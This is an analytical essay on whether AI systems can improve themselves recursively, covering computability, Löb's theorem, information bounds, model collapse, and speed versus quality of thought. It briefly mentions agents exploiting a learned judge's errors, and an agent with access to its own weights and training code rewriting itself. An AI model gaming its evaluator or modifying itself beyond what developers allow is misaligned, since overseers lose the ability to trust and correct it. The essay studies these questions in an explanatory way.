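A time-limited score can also mislead by rising while the system loses abilities. Suppose a system can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each new version becomes fast enough to solve one more task within the limit, but can no longer solve one of the others at any speed. After five versions, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

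These results concern the worst case, and Moser and colleagues say that they do not imply that self-improvement cannot happen. Human programmers also have no method for determining, for every possible program, whether a change improves it, yet they still improve software. The weak and compounding claims are therefore unaffected. The autonomous claim survives too, but no automatic evaluator that replaces people can be guaranteed to be right in every case. The theorems do not apply to an evaluator that consults people, though people can also be wrong.

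### Staying in one layer of computability

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a result that seems to limit what self-improvement can achieve. In this theory, a layer is the set of all yes-or-no problems that programs could solve using a given resource, such as a database. Suppose a program can compute the system's starting state and carry out each of its revisions. Then one larger program can simulate the entire process, including any revisions to the part that makes the revisions. Any problem the system becomes able to solve was therefore already in its starting layer. For example, a system that starts with ordinary computer programs never becomes able to solve the halting problem, however often it rewrites itself.

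A program's layer does not depend on how much time or memory it needs. A program that needs a billion years to solve a problem is in the same layer as one that needs a second, and the first chess programs are in the same layer as the best models of 2026. Lu says explicitly that the result does not limit practical improvement. The result would refute the view that self-improvement can solve uncomputable problems, but none of the three claims requires that.

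Another of Lu's results is more relevant to autonomy. It concerns a learner that gets its answers from a teacher and needs to know when it can safely stop asking. Suppose the learner is considering two possible rules for numbers written in binary. Rule A gives 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and rule B copies the third digit from the right.

| Number | In binary | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
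| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that asks about 3, 5 and 6 cannot tell the rules apart, even after passing three different tests. Asking about 1 would distinguish them. That question is easy to choose here because both rules are simple, but Lu proves that no general method can produce, for every pair of programs, a set of questions that would expose any difference between them. A system can therefore be ready to work without its evaluator but have no way to confirm that it is.

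### Trusting a successor

An AI that designs a cleverer successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because it would have to do all of the successor's thinking first. It needs some general reason to rely on the successor's reasoning. Suppose the AI and its successor each act only on what they can prove from a set of axioms T. A proof from T that whatever the successor proves is true would give the AI such a reason.

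Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents this. By the theorem, if T can prove the statement "if T proves S, then S is true", T can already prove S. So T can prove that its proofs of S are reliable only if it can prove S itself, which doesn't help with conclusions the successor has yet to reach. If T could prove that all its proofs are reliable, it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

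Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The AI can get around it for a while by using stronger axioms than its successor, namely T plus the assumption that proofs from T are correct. Its successor has only T and must give its own successor something weaker. An AI that starts with ten such assumptions, stacked one on top of another, can approve a line of ten successors before the assumptions run out.

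The Löbian obstacle applies when an AI requires proof and its successor is meant to reason from the same axioms. Engineers do not require proof when they replace one model with another, and people relied on arithmetic for thousands of years before anyone asked for a proof of its consistency. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a formal alternative to proof. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in a precise sense, comes to trust its own later probabilities, though it is much too slow to use. The obstacle does not affect the weak and compounding claims, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the autonomous version and a proof at the outset that the thousandth successor will still reason correctly about the first one's purpose.

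### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematicians can do something no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose has argued the same since 1989. If they are right, a machine researcher might lack a kind of insight that its makers have. Their argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and runs roughly as follows.

1. Any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".
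2. F cannot prove G, so G is true.
3. A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules is equivalent to some such F.
4. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So no such machine is equivalent to the human mathematician.

Most logicians reject step 4. The mathematician can see that G is true *if F is consistent*, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true without that condition, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Nobody could simply see this for a system complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do. In 1950, Turing had already considered Gödel's theorem as an objection to thinking machines. He answered that the theorem limits any particular machine, but nobody had shown that human minds are free of such limits. Penrose replied to critics that he meant conclusions mathematicians would accept after correcting their mistakes. But mathematicians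 would still need a way to recognise that an enormous system proved only such conclusions.

Even if the argument were sound, each machine would be unable to prove one sentence that people could prove. Its makers could add that sentence as an axiom, producing a new machine with a different sentence it could not prove. No known training method depends on such a sentence. If machines lacked an insight that mathematics needs more generally, their mathematical research should suffer. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids that includes an external force, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs written for the proof checker Lean. The manuscripts without a formal proof are weaker evidence, but the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines cannot do original mathematics. The argument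 therefore gives no good reason to doubt even the autonomous claim.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Another objection comes from experience with learning programs. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines the view that it is a "bootstrap fallacy" to think a machine could improve itself without limit. This view had a fairly strong following among AI researchers and cognitive scientists. For half a century, researchers had built programs that were supposed to learn and improve indefinitely, and every one had stalled.

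The examples people cited most were AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM used rules of thumb to invent mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also change its rules of thumb. Hall calls the choice of these two ironic, because they came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. Both worked well at first and then stopped making progress. Hall blames search, because as a program builds more complex things, the number of things it might try next grows faster than it can try them. With ten choices at every step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10 billion plans of ten.

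This "fallacy" is a generalisation from failures rather than a mistake in logic. Hall accepts it for many particular machines and asks whether it holds for all possible ones. He also notes that people might be able to build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might be able to build another equally intelligent one, without any of them being able to build a more intelligent one.

A more theoretical version of the objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Every learner needs one because any finite set of observations fits endlessly many patterns. The sequence 2, 4, 6, for example, could continue with 8 or any other number. A stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what can be learned, so the objection is that a general learner would be too slow to be usable. But a learner only has to do well in the world it is in, and most conceivable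 worlds have no regularities to learn. A learner can also change its bias, as Hall says science did when it replaced people's inborn ideas about up, down and solid ground with Newton's physics. He finds the scientific community the most convincing counterexample to the bootstrap fallacy, because it has no apparent limit on what it can learn and a machine might be able to imitate it.

Hall also appeals to Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Given enough data, it provably finds any regularity in them. Computers can't carry it out exactly, but they can approximate it more and more closely, so Hall concludes that no theorem could rule out learning beyond some fixed level. Each better approximation might still require far more computation than the last, and Hall calls the result only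 suggestive.

The bootstrap fallacy is relevant to the claim that improvements compound, and it was good evidence about the programs it described. Their feedback strength was evidently too low to sustain improvement. Newer experiments would have to determine whether this is also true of systems built on large models.

### How much information a closed program can gain

Information theory gives a more exact argument for a ceiling. The algorithmic information in an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Legg and Hutter use K to measure an environment's complexity. A million zeros contain very little algorithmic information, because a short loop can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits.

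Now take a deterministic program that rewrites itself with no input from outside. Its starting state s₀ and the number of steps t completely determine its state after t steps, s_t. "Start with s₀ and run it for t steps" is therefore a full description of the result, so

K(s_t) ≤ K(s₀) + log₂(t) + a small term

Here log₂(t) is roughly the number of bits needed to write down t, and the small term accounts for the fixed instructions and for marking where t ends. For a trillion steps, log₂(10^12) is about 40 bits, or five characters of plain text. A trillion times more steps would raise it only to about 80 bits. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this kind of argument to suggest that self-improving programs can gain very little knowledge by themselves.

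The inequality is correct, but a program can gain a great deal of ability while gaining almost no algorithmic information. A program that plays perfect chess would fit on a page or two, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to follow every line of play to the end and choose the best move. If it could run to completion, it could print a table of the best move in every possible position. The table would be enormous and very useful to a chess player, but it would contain hardly any more algorithmic information than the code. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, is a real example. If its random numbers came from a fixed formula, its trained weights contained little more algorithmic information than the rules of Go and the training program. Training still took it from a beginner's level to playing better than any person.

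Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, draw the same distinction between the information in data and the part a learner has had time to extract. In a version of their example, a row of 1,024 boxes contains one prize. The full row determines the prize's position, which takes 10 bits to specify. Someone with time to open half the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average, and someone who opens all of them gains all 10, although the row's contents are the same in both cases.

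AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, is the extreme case. At each step, it considers every program that could be generating its environment and rules out those that do not fit what has happened so far. It weights each remaining program by 2^(−length) and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This definition fits in a few lines. A computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of length at most l that take at most time t per step, and it needs roughly t × 2^l steps for each action. If l is just 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30. So a short program can be extraordinarily capable in principle but useless in practice because of its computing time, which the 40-bit bound does not cover.

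Real systems also take in information from outside. A gigabyte of new measurements can add as many as 8 billion bits, compared with the 40 bits from a trillion steps of working alone. Experiments bring in facts that no amount of calculation could supply. A proof checker is a short program, so it adds few bits, but its verdicts give a model new information about its proposals. The bound does rule out a sealed machine that works out facts about the outside world that don't follow from what it already contains. A self-improving AI that can use instruments or search the internet is not sealed.

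### Training on nothing but its own output

Suppose a model generates text, and its successor learns to imitate that text and does nothing else. Zenil and colleagues work out the best possible result. Let Q be the probabilities that the current model assigns to texts, and R those of the successor. The successor's average error in training is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) depends only on the current model, so the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the two models differ and is zero only when they are identical, so the ideal successor is an exact copy. If the current model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, an exact copy will also be right 70 percent of the time, however many rounds follow.

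A model trained only on a limited number of samples from its predecessor is worse than a copy of it. In the simplest mathematical case, if each model trains only on N samples from the previous one, each round loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 samples a round, about 37 percent of the original diversity is left after 1,000 rounds. Experimenters have observed a related decline in real models, which they call model collapse.

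The argument assumes that imitation is the only goal. That assumption fails if a program removes the wrong answers before training, and the successor can then approach 100 percent accuracy. It also fails if the successor trains on the model's most common answer to each question, which requires no outside checker. This method works on questions the model usually gets right, but if the model gives the same wrong answer 70 percent of the time, the successor will learn to give it every time.

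Outside information does not have to remain a fixed share of the training data. In a simple model, Zenil and colleagues mix some real data into each round and calculate how much of the original error remains. If the share of real data is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the error is left after 99 rounds, even though the share shrinks toward zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Whether the error approaches zero depends on whether the shares, added up over all the rounds, grow without limit.

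According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and the Singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use this term for constructing explicit hypotheses, such as programs or equations, and testing them, which a neural network can also do. They say that leading developers have adopted such methods, and name Fable and Astra as examples. In a separate test of 26 smaller language models, they found that none predicted digits as Solomonoff induction would, but an improvement loop does not need ideal prediction. Their main result refutes the compounding claim for pure imitation but leaves it open for a loop with a useful evaluator.

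### Conditions for learning in a closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks what a system would need to keep improving without new information from outside. He imagines a sealed system that contains a learning agent, and an outside observer who judges the agent but cannot send anything in. He names three conditions for continued improvement.

- **Feedback.** Something inside the system must score the agent's outputs, and the scores must continue to agree with what the observer wants.
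- **Coverage.** The agent must keep producing experience varied enough to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback is not enough, since an agent that never tries the best option will never learn that it is the best.
- **Scale.** There must be enough computing power and memory.

If all three hold, Schaul argues, only the available resources limit the improvement. His example is a sealed system with a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a point for each new proof that passes the checker, and it can invent intermediate results for later use. In time it might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. This is consistent with the 40-bit bound, because a short program can check every possible proof in order of length until one proves the hypothesis, so any proof it finds contains very little algorithmic information.

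Schaul admitted that mathematics avoids the hardest condition, because a proof checker's feedback does not become less reliable as the agent improves. He judged that no training method of the time had adequate feedback for language in general. Predicting the next word is only loosely related to what users want. Human ratings match what people want, but they come from outside the system. A learned judge can be part of the system, but the agent can learn to exploit its errors. Chen and colleagues likewise found in their survey that self-improvement was strongest where a formal checker scored the changes and weakest where the system assessed itself.

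Schaul proposes giving the agent many narrow games, each with its own reliable score, because one score for everything would be too hard to get right. He suggests that a higher-level critic choose which games are worth playing. The critic can wait to see whether a game was useful, which is easier than judging every answer. But choosing what to practise means setting the system's direction, so his proposal makes the autonomous claim more plausible without removing its hardest requirement. His conditions also permit the compounding claim without establishing it, since a system could meet all three and keep improving forever, but more slowly every year.

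### The proposed introspection threshold

Von Neumann suspected that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself recursively without human help only if it has an adequate description of itself that it can run, evaluate and change. They call this ability introspection, but do not use the term to imply consciousness.

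They prove that programs with this ability exist, assuming the simulation has a step limit and the parts that score and modify the code always finish. They also prove that a finite, self-contained program with complete control over its own modification must include a description of itself. The threshold remains a conjecture, and they note that crossing it would not guarantee better performance, which also depends on how well the system scores and chooses its changes.

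Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models fall short because they have only partial access to their own workings and no authority to change all of them. That judgement depends on what counts as the system. A model on its own cannot list its billions of weights. But an agent whose harness gives it access to the weight files, the training code and a spare computer can run a copy of itself, test it, change it and test it again, even if the model cannot describe any of its weights. Designing a successor requires even less, since the designer has to understand and test the new system but need not simulate itself. The conjecture probably requires too much if it applies to the model alone. If it applies to the whole agent, the remaining barrier to the autonomous claim may be largely what developers allow the agent to access and how well it chooses its changes.

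## Faster machines and different kinds of cognition

An AI company can buy more computing power much more predictably than it can invent a better way for a machine to think. If speed could replace better thinking, self-improvement would need little more than money and electricity. Speed is enough for some problems, but for others a machine with a poor method would need longer than the age of the universe, and making it a million times faster would hardly help.

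### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a person's that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say precisely what. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

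Vinge still thought a weakly superhuman mind would be formidable. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could work on an escape plan for three years while the captors experienced about a minute and a half.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the possibilities in three. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes them as follows:

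- A **speed superintelligence** does what a person does, but faster. Bostrom expected digital hardware to allow this, since its components could be ten million times faster than neurons.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at tasks that it can split into parts and work on simultaneously, and it improves by adding members or organising them better.
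- A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. It need not be faster than people, or better at the things they already do. Bostrom compared the difference to the one between people and other animals.

Bostrom also separated what each kind of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. A speed superintelligence might be unable to solve a problem itself but able to design a quality superintelligence that can. He thought each kind could eventually produce the others, so all of them can indirectly do the same things.

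Two minds differ in *speed* when one does the same thinking in less time, and in *quality* when one solves problems the other could not solve with any practical amount of extra time. Enough speed can look like quality from outside. Genewein and colleagues set the standard for superintelligence at about what ten thousand experts could do in ten years, or 100,000 years of work in total. A single expert running a million times faster could do that work in about five weeks. Genewein and colleagues also find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems running at very high speed would amount to superintelligence, even though no single one of them would think better than a person.

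### The argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, argues that no mind can surpass people as far as people surpass insects. His argument starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any calculation that follows definite steps. Turing also showed that a single Turing machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. A laptop can therefore run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory.

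*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) applies this to minds. It argues that thinking is a form of computation and the brain is a general-purpose computer, so a brain can think anything that an artificial mind can. The only limits are speed and memory, and people can overcome those with the same technology that the artificial mind uses. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch also infers from universality that artificial general intelligence must be possible, since a program can in principle emulate anything a physical object does, including a brain.

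Deutsch extends the argument from calculation to understanding. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* reproduces Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper already do. If the obstacle is something else, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to an appeal to the supernatural. He therefore calls people "universal explainers", and expects any true artificial general intelligence to be one too.

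One participant in that discussion objects that a limit on quantity can become a limit on quality, because a mind with finite memory can hold only theories up to a certain size. Another points out that people who were not universal explainers could not tell, since they could not think of the ideas they were missing. A third says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of advanced mathematics but would have had no idea why he was doing it. He would have been like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

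Deutsch and Vinge both think that an animal's mind would need a different program to match a human's, and that speed would not supply it. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch says that someone could probably give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, which he regards as installing a program. He and Vinge disagree about whether any program could be as far above the human mind as the human mind is above the ape's. Patel doubts that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of human brains.

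Speed also matters more than the phrase "limited only by speed and memory" suggests. Suppose a language model has 500 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight for every word it produces. A person could carry out the same program with pencil and paper, but at one operation a second, the first word would take about 32,000 years. Deutsch concedes to Patel that people could not solve some problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, in the age of the universe.

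### The shortest route through twenty cities

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit each of n cities once and return home by the shortest route. The obvious method is to measure every route. From a fixed starting city, he can visit the others in (n − 1)! orders, where (n − 1)! means (n − 1) × (n − 2) × … × 1. Every route has the same length in both directions, so he only has to measure half of them. For 20 cities, that leaves about 6 × 10^16 routes.

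In 1962, Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a better method, now usually called Held–Karp. Suppose the salesman has left home, visited a particular set of ten cities and ended in one of them, say Lyon. He could have visited the other nine in 362,880 orders, but the best way to continue is the same for all of them. Held–Karp therefore keeps only the shortest of these partial routes and discards the rest, along with every longer route that begins with them. It does this for small sets of cities first, then uses the results for larger sets. This takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 4 × 10^8 for 20.

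The table below gives approximate times for an ordinary machine that does a billion steps a second and a fast machine that does a million times as many. Measuring one route counts as one step.

| Cities | Every route, ordinary machine | Every route, fast machine | Held–Karp, ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 years | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds |
| 24 | 400,000 years | 5 months | 10 seconds |
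| 30 | 140 trillion years | 140 million years | 16 minutes |
| 38 | more than 10^26 years | more than 10^20 years | 5 days |

A millionfold increase in speed lets a machine check every route through 24 cities in the time it previously needed for 20, because each additional city multiplies the work by more than 20. With Held–Karp, where each city roughly doubles the work, the same increase takes the machine from 20 cities to 38. A better method therefore makes additional speed more valuable, although memory can then become the constraint. For 38 cities, a straightforward version of Held–Karp needs to store about ten trillion intermediate results.

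People have also found much better methods than Held–Karp. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found a tour of 49 cities and proved that no other was shorter. There are about 6 × 10^60 possible routes, too many for any foreseeable machine to check, but they added a small number of inequalities that ruled out vast numbers of routes at once. In 2006, researchers used later versions of this method to find the shortest route through 85,900 points on a microchip.

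One reply to Deutsch is that universality guarantees that the slower machine in these examples could run the better program if given it, but does not help the machine find that program. If minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge, then knowledge has to include knowing the right method, and a machine might need an impractical amount of time to discover it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some differences in efficiency are so large that they count as differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book.

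Computer scientists usually distinguish between *polynomial* and *exponential* time. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², while in exponential time it grows like 2ⁿ. In most real cases, polynomial methods are usable and exponential ones are not. Aaronson admits that the distinction can mislead, because a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes n^10,000. Deutsch's own field, quantum computing, relies on differences of this kind. An ordinary computer could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can, but for some problems, including finding the prime factors of large numbers, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer steps than any known method for ordinary machines.

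A self-improving system with a good evaluator faces a similar problem. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel considered a machine that looks for a proof of at most n symbols. Checking one candidate is easy, but trying them all takes far too long, as with the Gödel machine. Whether a much faster general method exists is essentially the open question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all specialists assume that the answer is no. If they are right, a system with a perfect proof checker and a very fast machine still needs a good way to choose which proofs to try.

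In chess, if each position allows about 30 moves, a program that follows every line of play and becomes 900 times faster can look only two moves further ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. A standard method, alpha–beta pruning, skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best, it lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Deutsch says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's design of 1948 has come from narrowing the search in such ways. He overlooks hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. But this speed was useful because its program already ignored most lines of play. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic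 domain.

The route problem proves that differences between methods can be too large for speed to overcome, but not that methods of AI research differ this much or that people use the worse method. Many hard problems also have approximate solutions that are nearly as useful as exact ones. Programs can find routes through millions of cities that are at most a few percent longer than the shortest, and an AI researcher rarely needs the best possible training method, only a better one than last year's.

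### Work that has to happen in order

The fast machine in the table does every step in less time, but a data centre gets most of its power by doing many steps at once on thousands of chips. Processor clock rates have risen little since the mid-2000s, so newer chips also get much of their advantage from doing more calculations in parallel. When the steps are independent, doing them in parallel works as well as doing each one faster. For example, a hundred machines can test a hundred proposed changes to a training method in the time it takes to test one. If each change has a 1 percent chance of working, there is a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

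Parallel machines do not help when each step needs the result of the previous one. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula for the effect:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

where p is the share of the original time spent on work that can be divided, and N is the number of machines working on it. If 90 percent of a job can be divided, ten machines finish it 5.3 times as fast and a thousand machines 9.9 times as fast. However many machines there are, the speed-up never reaches 10, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before.

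Training a model contains such a chain, because each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. A company with more chips can process more examples before each adjustment, which makes the adjustment more accurate. Beyond a certain number of examples, though, the direction of the adjustment hardly changes, and additional chips are largely wasted. Writing text contains another chain, since a language model normally has to choose one word before it can work out the next. Companies can add chips to serve a million users at once, but this doesn't let a model finish writing a single long argument much sooner.

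Experiments often have to be done in sequence, because the result of one determines which is worth running next. Genewein and colleagues expect that even digital researchers who think faster than people will have to wait for larger and larger experiments. To a researcher running a million times faster than a person, an hour-long experiment would seem to take 114 years. Faster chips would shorten delays that involve calculation, but they would do much less to speed up growing cells, building a chip factory or seeing how people use a product.

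Adding more minds has the same drawback as adding more chips, with the added overhead of communication. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person who runs ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one. A single fast system could therefore in principle do anything a comparable group can, but a group cannot always match the single system. The usual argument for groups is that their members have different knowledge and approaches, but according to the summary, a fast system could try different approaches one after another.

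### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, suits parallel hardware unusually well. It is a stack of layers, each of which works on all the words of the input at once, combining information from different positions and passing the results to the next layer. One pass through the stack produces one new word. The designer fixes the number of layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps in a single pass stays the same however long the input is.

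William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that if a transformer stores numbers with limited precision, a circuit of fixed depth can compute any function the transformer computes in one pass. These circuits belong to a class called TC⁰, in which the number of components may grow with the input but the number of layers may not. Most specialists believe that circuits in this class cannot solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time. If they are right, no choice of weights lets one of these transformers solve all such problems in one pass.

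For example, suppose there are five different cups in a row and a list of instructions, each of which puts them in a new order. A person would follow the instructions one by one. A team could work faster by having each member combine two neighbouring instructions into one, so that 1,024 instructions become 512, then 256, and so on until one is left after ten rounds. Every doubling of the list adds a round, so a system with a fixed number of rounds can't use this method on lists beyond a certain length. Specialists believe that no other method can handle lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds either, though nobody has proved it.

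Running a finished model on a faster chip produces the same answer sooner, and more chips do not add layers to it. Letting the model write down intermediate steps does help, because each word it writes begins a new pass through the layers. In the example, it could write the order of the cups after each instruction, then read that line before working on the next. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words before answering can perform a chain of up to a million layer-steps instead of 100.

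*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that how much computational power a transformer gains by writing out intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
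| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can keep track of, such as the order of the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a small change to the standard architecture. They also describe what a model could do with the right weights, which training might never find. The reasoning models that Apple tested in 2025 made mistakes on the medium-sized Hanoi puzzles even though they had room to write out the solutions. But the limit on a single pass concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a large model may handle every case that comes up in practice.

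These theorems make the universality argument more precise. A transformer restricted to one pass is not close to the general-purpose computer that Deutsch has in mind, but it comes close when it can write as many notes as it needs. This takes more computing time, because the model runs thousands of times instead of once. Long written reasoning was impractical when chips were too slow or expensive for that. Faster and cheaper chips have made it practical, which has given models abilities that they could not have gained from a faster single pass.

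### How much past progress came from computing power

Researchers can compare the contributions of computing power and better methods by estimating how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods need a third as much as last year's, algorithms have become three times as efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to growth in computing power.

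Genewein and colleagues combine estimates of this kind into one growth rate. The compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. The product is about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. They also cite a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, who combined many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 6-fold a year.

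On a scale where every doubling counts equally, better hardware accounts for about 17 percent of this growth, higher spending for 38 percent and better algorithms for 45 percent. If the algorithmic rate is 6 times a year rather than 3, the shares are 13, 29 and 58 percent. These shares describe growth in effective compute, while Ho and colleagues divided up improvements in performance, so the two sets of figures need not agree. Hardware contributes least in both cases. If it improves 1.5 times a year, a millionfold improvement would take 34 years.

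Dividing progress this way assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier estimates implied that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. Together, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in published work added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

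Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether some innovations become more valuable with scale. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer became much more valuable as the amount of compute grew. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. When they extrapolated this trend to the largest models, they could account for a total gain of 6,930 times, most of it from this one change.

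Suppose, for example, that an innovation doubles training efficiency in a small experiment, and that this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With a million times as much compute, it would make training 128 times as efficient. A laboratory that could run only the small experiment would see little reason to think the innovation important.

The figure of 6,930 is an uncertain extrapolation, since nobody trains an LSTM with the compute of a leading model. The finding also conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues, based on earlier research, that algorithmic progress consists mainly of many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Both may be partly right, because there can be many useful small improvements while a single architecture supplies most of the gain at the largest scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress can't be cleanly divided between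 compute and algorithms, because the transformer needed large amounts of compute to show its full value, and that compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

### What more computing power does for the loop

The simplest benefit of faster hardware for a self-improving system is that each round ends sooner, at least until approvals, physical experiments and the delivery of new chips take up most of each round. If the system proposes the same changes as before, it will reach the same stopping point, only earlier. For example, the self-optimising program that Yampolskiy described runs out of improvements even on a fast machine.

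A company could instead keep the length of each round the same and do more in it. With ten times the compute, it can test ten times as many ideas or train a much larger model. It might find improvements it would have missed on the old hardware, including those that look unimpressive in small experiments. Vinge similarly thought that human-level machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because developers would need the extra power to work through many false starts in writing the software.

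Training can also store the results of a large search permanently in a network's weights. AlphaGo Zero considered many possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to choose the moves that the search had found. The improved network made the next search better. After millions of games, the network could choose strong moves with far less calculation than it had taken to discover them. A program without enough computing power to play those games could not have acquired this skill in any practical amount of time. It is less clear how often this kind of training gives language models new abilities and how often it brings out abilities they already had.

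In both cases, more computing power made a difference in quality because the system already had a reasonable way to propose improvements and recognise good ones. Training an LSTM a thousand times longer would not have turned it into a transformer. People had to invent the transformer, and a machine that takes over that work needs some of the same ability, however fast it runs. Vinge's aside about the dog also leaves open where that ability would come from. Rewiring would help the dog, but it can't rewire itself at any speed, whereas an AI that can already do some AI research might be able to use its extra speed to look for a better design.

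## Evolution, culture and the brain as precedents

Undirected evolution has already produced minds that can do AI research. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that this should give engineers confidence. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought human and animal brains do the same for intelligence.

### The argument from evolution

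The argument runs as follows.

1. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, without miracles.
2. A brain is a physical system, and its parts follow physical laws.
3. So some arrangement of matter can think as well as a person does.
4. Engineers can plan ahead and reuse a good idea in a new design, and evolution can do neither.
5. So engineers can probably build something that thinks as well as a person, or better.

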